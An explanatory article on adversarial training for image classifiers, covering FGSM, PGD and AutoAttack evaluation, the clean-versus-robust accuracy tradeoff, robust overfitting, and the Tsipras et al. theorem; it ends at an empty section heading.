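# Adversarial training and latent adversarial training on image classifiers: how they work and what they cost in accuracy

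## Adversarial examples, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Adversarial training prepares an image classifier to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered the image to make it fail. During training, an algorithm searches for a small change to each image's pixels that raises the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier then learns from the changed image. Latent adversarial training makes such changes to the numbers that the network computes between the image and the answer. However, adversarially trained classifiers tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images. Assessing this tradeoff requires measuring accuracy on both unaltered and altered images, and accuracy on altered images depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to break the classifier.

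### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The computer represents the picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so 3,072 values in all. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1.

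A neural network turns this list into a label in stages, called layers. Roughly, each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The layers before the last are the hidden layers, and the values they produce for an image are its hidden activations. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ to probabilities.

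The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%. Standard training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole training set many times.

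An attacker can hold the weights fixed and apply the same calculation to the pixels. The resulting gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss, which is most of what the attacker needs to make an adversarial example.

Most experiments use one or more of three public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, which makes it much harder to classify. The version of ImageNet that researchers normally use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

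### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers documented such inputs for deep networks in 2013. Measuring a classifier's resistance to them requires a precise definition of "slightly". This definition is called the threat model, and it is the set of changes an attacker may make. It is usually specified by a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change) and a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, which is the largest size allowed.

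In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208, and can change every other pixel in the same way at the same time. Each value moves by at most about 3% of its range. A value near the end of the scale has less room, so a 3 can go up to 11 but only down to 0.

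The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it on one colour value, moving it halfway across its range, or spread it evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, moving each by only about 2.3 of the 255 levels. The $\ell_\infty$ budget does not allow that single large change but allows far more total change when it is spread out, so neither set of allowed images contains the other.

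*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark and leaderboard, fixes the budgets at 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) and 0.5 ($\ell_2$) for both CIFAR datasets and at 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) for ImageNet. Researchers chose such values by convention, so that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed set. Croce and colleagues grant that resisting these small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. For example, an attacker could rotate a street sign or put a sticker on it, and no such norm budget describes those changes.

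A threat model also covers what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, which RobustBench assumes, the attacker has the full network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker must either submit images and look at the outputs, or build adversarial examples on another network and hope they also work on the target.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. With 3,072 inputs,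 an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and a budget of 8/255 per input, the shift is about 4.8, which could easily overturn a decision. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the sum by about 0.09.

### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this explanation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as if it were linear around the image and takes one full-sized step:

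$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to an ImageNet photograph.

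For a linear model such as logistic regression, this single step is exactly the worst allowed change. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the attack on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale digits. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the attacked ones, at a budget of 0.25. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is meant to be fast rather than to find the best adversarial example.

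Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with many short ones. The word "descent" comes from optimization, but the attack tries to increase the loss. In the $\ell_\infty$ case it runs as follows.

1. Start at the original image $x^0$, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
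4. Project back into the allowed set: reset any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $f_\theta$ for the network:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

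Suppose a pixel has a value of 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. If the random start puts the value at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. Unlike FGSM, PGD recomputes the gradient at each new image, so it can reverse a pixel's direction when the best direction changes. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

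Careful testers also restart PGD from several random points and keep the worst outcome for each image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical setup of 20 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, with three restarts.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the field's reference attack and the inner loop of adversarial training. They supported this choice with an experiment in which PGD, started from 100,000 random points around a single image, reached many different end points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment was decent evidence for the networks they examined, but it could not rule out networks whose gradients are misleading from every starting point. Several later defenses produced such networks.

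### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image that the network misclassifies without an attack counts as wrong in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every allowed change. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers use attacks to search for changes that cause a misclassification. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the ideal value, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

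The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show how much room this leaves. Every row below uses the same adversarially trained network and the same budget, 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with standard training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
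| PGD, 7 steps, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |

Testing this network only with FGSM would have given a robust accuracy of 56%, ten points higher than its accuracy under 20-step PGD. Testing it only with adversarial images generated against a standard network would have made it look almost invulnerable.

The gap can be far larger than ten points. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, starting each step from the unmodified image. It reached 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to withstand the attack it trains on but nothing stronger. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked a training run in which, around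 the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy under FGSM suddenly jumped while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Measuring only FGSM accuracy would have made the network look much more robust.

PGD can also miss adversarial examples because the gradient doesn't lead to them, a problem researchers call gradient masking. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 in computer arithmetic and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 defense whose gradients were zero almost everywhere. PGD barely worked on the original network, but dividing the logits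 by a constant made the attack effective.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One version raises the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine specific wrong classes per image and uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, so rescaling the logits does not affect it. The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and the tester then checks whether that change fits the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks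 fail on it. For one CIFAR-10 defense in Croce and Hein's tests, with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, the two Auto-PGD versions reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, FAB did not reduce it, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The combined figure was 18.50%, lower than for any single attack, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

AutoAttack has been the standard test since 2020, when it lowered nearly all the published robust accuracies it was checked against. Its result is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so RobustBench also lists a "best known" robust accuracy wherever an attack designed for a particular defense has lowered the figure further. The benchmark excludes some kinds of model, such as those with random components, because standard attacks are unreliable on them.

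The four parts of AutoAttack now overlap a good deal on ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing on its models that the two Auto-PGD versions had missed. Some researchers shorten the test for this reason. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its figures are about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. The difference is small, but some papers claim improvements of the same size.

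### Comparing models on two numbers

Suppose three networks have taken the same test, with the same attack and budget. The figures are invented.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 40% |
| B | 87% | 55% |
| C | 85% | 50% |

The models rank A, B, C by clean accuracy and B, C, A by robust accuracy. B beats C on both, so nobody choosing by these two numbers has a reason to pick C. Whether A is better than B or C depends on how much the user values each kind of accuracy. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other tested model is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one.

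Choosing between A and B takes a judgement about use. If a fraction $q$ of incoming images are attacked ones, A gets $94 - 54q$ percent right on average and B gets $87 - 32q$. The lines cross at $q \approx 0.32$, so A is the better choice unless roughly a third of all images come from an attacker. (A user for whom one successful attack costs more than a thousand ordinary mistakes would weigh things differently.)

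Combining the two accuracies into one number hides this judgement. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the plain mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. With the invented figures, the mean is 71 for B, 67.5 for C and 67 for A, so C, a model with no use, ranks above A, which many users would want. Bunzel (2026) keeps the two accuracies separate in *VanillaBench*, arguing that the trade-off is inherently two-dimensional.

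The gap between clean and robust accuracy is also a poor score. A program that answers "cat" for every image has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and no attack can widen the gap. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD behaved almost the same way, predicting one fixed class for every image.

A model's place on the frontier also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure robust accuracy. If a stronger attack lowered B's robust accuracy to 45% and left C's at 50%, C would join the frontier without any retraining.

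## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (2017)

Mądry and colleagues posted their adversarial training method in 2017 and published it at a conference the next year. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 87.3% on ordinary test images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained classifiers on FGSM examples in 2014. Mądry and colleagues defined what a robust classifier should achieve, derived a training procedure from that definition, and used PGD where earlier researchers had used a single step. Many researchers later built defenses on this procedure or used it as a baseline.

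### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes the threat model allows, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with labels $y$. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that raises the loss most on each image. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses, called the robust loss, as low as possible.

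If a network's cross-entropy loss on an image is below 0.69 at the worst allowed change, no attack within the budget can make the network mislabel the image. This is because a network that mislabels an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69. A low loss under PGD doesn't guarantee this, since PGD can miss the worst change.

### The linear case

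For a linear classifier, the inner maximization has an exact solution. Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a classifier that computes $w^\top x + b$ and answers with its sign. The margin, $y(w^\top x + b)$, is positive when the answer is right. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, the worst attack moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$ against its weight:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w^\top (x+\delta) + b\big) = y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

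The $\ell_1$ norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the budget is 0.1 and the label is +1. The attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. An image with a margin of 0.5 drops to 0.15 and is still classified correctly, but one with a margin of 0.3 drops to −0.05 and is misclassified.

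Adversarial training of this classifier is therefore the same as standard training with $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ subtracted from every margin. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not help, because the margin and the deduction both grow tenfold. The classifier has to shift its weight towards inputs that differ between the classes by more than the attacker can undo. If an input adds 0.04 to the average margin per unit of weight but the attacker can subtract 0.1, adversarial training tends to push its weight towards zero. That input is useful on clean images, which hints at why clean accuracy falls.

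### The gradient at the inner maximum

To update the weights, the training algorithm needs the gradient of the inner maximum. That looks awkward, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from 1967, removes the difficulty. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation $\delta^*$, held fixed:

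$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

So the algorithm can find the worst version of an image and then train on it as if it were an ordinary image. The linear case confirms this. For a label of +1, the worst-case margin $w^\top x + b - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ has the gradient $x - \varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ with respect to the weights, as long as no weight is zero. This gradient equals the attacked image, and differentiating the margin with the attacked image held fixed gives the same result.

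The formula holds only if the loss varies smoothly with the weights, the perturbation is the worst one, and no other perturbation is equally bad. Real networks can violate all of these conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

PGD also finds only local maxima. The 2017 paper argues that the theorem still holds on a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the global one, so the update at least lowers the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found. This is a weaker guarantee than lowering the robust loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a perturbation other than the worst one produces an update of zero, so training cannot proceed. *Adversarial Robustness Against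 the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply but notes that training seems to work anyway.

A subtler problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the robust loss, provided that gradient is not zero. In 2023, *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gave a counterexample in which such a step raises the robust loss at any learning rate (the size of the weight updates).

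A linear classifier with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights are (1, 0), the bias $b$ is zero, the budget is 0.1 and the image is (0.12, 0) with label +1, so the worst-case margin is 0.02. Since the second weight is zero, the attacker can set the second input anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 without changing the margin. If the attack returns (0.02, 0.1), training moves the weights in that direction, say to (1.02, 0.1). The attacker then switches the second input to −0.1, and the worst-case margin becomes 1.02 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0104, about half what it was. Averaging the updates for the tied attacks (0.02, 0.1) and (0.02, −0.1) would have kept the second weight at zero and raised the margin slightly.

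*Finding Actual Descent Directions* turns this idea into a training method that combines the gradients of several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization (a common layer that rescales activations). On the usual networks, which have ReLU units and batch normalization, ordinary PGD training did better. The flaw in the corollary seems to do little harm in practice.

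In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that if an attacker and a linear classifier take turns playing their best responses, training may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier. Mądry and colleagues' procedure updates the weights in small steps instead of playing full best responses, and in their experiments the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

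### The training loop and its cost

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels on the 0–255 scale and ran the loop as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training images and apply random crops and flips, as in standard training.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget.
3. Run seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, with the current weights held fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
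5. Move the weights a little against this gradient.
6. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

Training computes the loss only on the adversarial images. The attack has to start again each time an image is used, because the weights have changed since the last pass. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start on the next pass.

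Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a weight update in standard training, so an update with $K$ steps takes roughly $K+1$ times as much, or eight times as much for $K = 7$. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that standard training of a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes (13 hours), while seven-step adversarial training took 5,418 minutes (nearly four days). Most laboratories at the time did not have enough computing power to use the method on ImageNet, for which one group that Shafahi and colleagues cite used 128 GPUs.

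"Adversarial Training for Free!" describes a faster method that computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, and trains on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, and the network reached 85.96% accuracy on clean images and 46.82% under a 20-step PGD attack. The network trained with seven-step PGD reached 87.25% and 45.84%. Single-step training can also shorten training, but it risks catastrophic overfitting.

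### Network size and the strength of the training attack

Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of residual network, a standard architecture for images, on CIFAR-10. The wide network had layers ten times as wide as the simple one. They trained three versions of each, one on unmodified images, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
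|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Changing from standard to PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one. The extra width raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points, so on this dataset a larger network mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why robustness needs more capacity. A robust classifier has to put the whole box of allowed changes around each training image on the right side of the boundary, rather than just the image itself, and that can take a much more complicated boundary.

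In the FGSM rows, both networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. This is possible because accuracy under attack is measured only on the attacked copy of each image. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its one step, and a network can learn to recognize the label from the resulting pattern, a failure called label leaking. PGD reduced both networks' accuracy to zero.

The number of PGD steps used in training also affects clean and robust accuracy. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, a network trained with two steps reached 67.94% clean accuracy and 17.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD. A network trained with seven steps reached 59.87% and 22.76%, and one with standard training reached 78.84% and 0%. Increasing the steps from two to seven at the same perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy by 8.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 5.7 points.

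MNIST was much easier. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 0.4 points, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the network still classified 89.3% of the digits correctly under their strongest PGD attack, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer effectively compared each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. This works on digits because they are nearly black and white, but it doesn't work on photographs. Mądry and colleagues also built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image.

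### Clean and robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network for a public contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), and released its weights in December of that year. Later papers usually quote this network's figures, which are 87.14% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With standard training, the same architecture reaches about 95.0% clean accuracy, but Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.00% accuracy under the same kind of attack.

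Other researchers then used stronger attacks to try to lower the network's robust accuracy. In August 2018, PGD with ten random restarts reduced it to 45.21%, and a newer attack, the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, reduced it to 44.71%. In 2020, Croce and Hein reduced it to 44.04% with AutoAttack. The total drop was three points, while some other defenses lost 30 points or more in the same tests. This small drop is the best evidence that the network's robustness was real and not an effect of masked gradients.

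Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised robust accuracy by 44. By the same calculation as for the invented models A and B, the adversarially trained network classifies more images correctly on average than the normally trained one when more than about 15% of the images are attacked.

### Clean accuracy at larger training budgets

A larger training budget allows more damaging changes, and clean accuracy falls further. *MMA Training* (2018) shows this on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_2$ norm. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training sets a separate budget for each training image, roughly the size of the smallest change that makes the network err, up to a cap. The three networks below differ only in the cap. The last three columns give robust accuracy at different test budgets, under a combination of white-box attacks and attacks computed on other networks.

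| Cap in training | Clean | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 | Budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 37.75% | 15.58% |
| 2.0 | 84.22% | 65.91% | 45.66% | 27.40% |
| 3.0 | 82.11% | 64.22% | 46.41% | 30.23% |

Raising the cap from 1.0 to 3.0 lowered clean accuracy by 5.9 points. It nearly doubled robust accuracy at a budget of 1.5, but lowered it by 2 points at a budget of 0.5, so training for large attacks is worse on both measures if only small attacks are expected. The gains also shrink quickly as the cap rises. Going from 2.0 to 3.0 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy at a budget of 1.0 by less than one point. A second set of runs with a different random seed gave clean accuracies of 88.92%, 85.16% and 81.79%, so the decline is much larger than the variation between runs.

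Adversarially trained networks also lose clean accuracy on ImageNet. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. The baseline, which used the original training, had a clean accuracy of 76.19%, and most of the networks that scored lower were adversarially trained.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

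The wide CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly, with an average loss of 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class. But it misclassified more than half of the attacked test images, so most of that robustness did not carry over to new images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout training. The schedule cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the robust loss on the training images kept decreasing. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the attack is the same one used in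 training, and the network withstands it more often on training images than on new ones.

The same thing happened on every dataset tested, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These are the robust accuracies in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
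| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In standard training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so researchers had good reason to train for as long as they could. In adversarial training, this habit reduced robustness. Early stopping avoids the loss by keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy peaked. Choosing that point on the test set would slightly bias the result, so Rice and colleagues also set aside 1,000 training images to choose it. With a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% when they chose the point using the test set itself.

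Much of the apparent progress since 2017 also came from early stopping, because newer methods at their best point were compared with plain adversarial training after its robust accuracy had fallen. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust errors, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers generally considered a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping early, and that TRADES fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and 20-step attack.

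Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, masking out a patch of each image (cutout) and blending pairs of images (mixup). At the end of training, these gave robust accuracies between 44.8% and 51.2%, all below the 53.1% from early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their peak robust accuracy was lower. Larger networks reached higher peaks, but their robust accuracy still dropped afterwards. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor modern deep-learning theory fully explains this overfitting. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, count it among the faults of algorithms built on the min-max objective, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the classifier minimizes.

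In Croce and Hein's tests, an early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues had 85.34% accuracy on clean images and 53.42% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower than the 2017 contest network's, and its accuracy under attack was 9.4 points higher. Early stopping may not account for all of the gain, since the two networks also differ in architecture and training schedule.

Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier, the smaller network's best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. The adversarially trained network at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, from a 2024 paper, used 300 million additional synthetic images. It has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack.

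## Why training for robustness can lower clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in every CIFAR-10 experiment described so far. This drop may come from the training method, in which case a better method could avoid it. Or the classification problem itself may not allow both clean and robust accuracy to be high. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that such problems exist by constructing one simple enough to work through by hand. Researchers still disagree about whether classifying photographs resembles that problem.

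### A problem in which no classifier has both

The problem has two equally likely classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, called features, which play the role of pixels:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

In this example, the first feature equals the label with probability $p = 0.95$. Each of the other $d = 10{,}000$ features comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other.

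A single weak feature is nearly useless, because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03 in the direction of the label, but a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. Moving each weak feature by that amount against the label changes the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the average has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. The same attack can move the first feature from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign.

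| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack of 0.015 | Attack of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.87% | 93.32% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the first feature | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues call the first feature robust and the weak features non-robust. The weak features correlate with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation within the perturbation budget. Standard training uses any feature that correlates with the label. Adversarial training has to ignore the non-robust features, so the classifier loses the information in them on clean images too.

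The formula for linear classifiers in the previous section gives the same result. Per unit of weight, each weak feature adds 0.03 to the average margin and the attacker subtracts 0.06, so adversarial training pushes the feature's weight to zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, with a slightly larger mean shift of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$. After standard training, its clean accuracy was more than 99% and its robust accuracy was less than 1%. After adversarial training, both were $p$.

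### The bound for all classifiers

A cleverer combination of the features might seem to offer a way out. The main theorem rules this out for every classifier, linear or not. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an attack of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta = 0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the bound is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the bound on robust accuracy by 19 points.

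To prove the bound, let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is correct, and $B$ its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. Its overall clean error is $pA + (1-p)B$. An attack of $2\eta$ gives the weak features the distribution they have in the other class, so an attacked input with label +1 and a correct first feature has the same distribution as a clean input with label −1 and a wrong first feature. Answering +1 is an error on the clean input but correct on the attacked one, so $B$ is the classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs whose first feature is correct. By the same argument, $A$ is its accuracy on those whose first feature is wrong. Averaged over both labels, its accuracy under this attack is therefore $pB + (1-p)A$. For a given clean error $\delta$, this is largest when $A = 0$ and $B = \delta/(1-p)$, which gives the bound.

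For example, suppose that when the first feature conflicts with the weak features, a classifier follows the first feature a fifth of the time and the weak features otherwise. On clean data they conflict in 5% of cases, so the classifier gets about 1% of inputs wrong. Under attack they conflict in 95% of cases, and the classifier is right in a fifth of those, which is 19% of all inputs.

The theorem concerns the distribution itself, so neither more training data nor a larger network would help. But its result depends on the size of the attack. With a budget of 0.015, half the mean shift, the averaging classifier keeps 93.32% accuracy.

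### Evidence from digits and photographs

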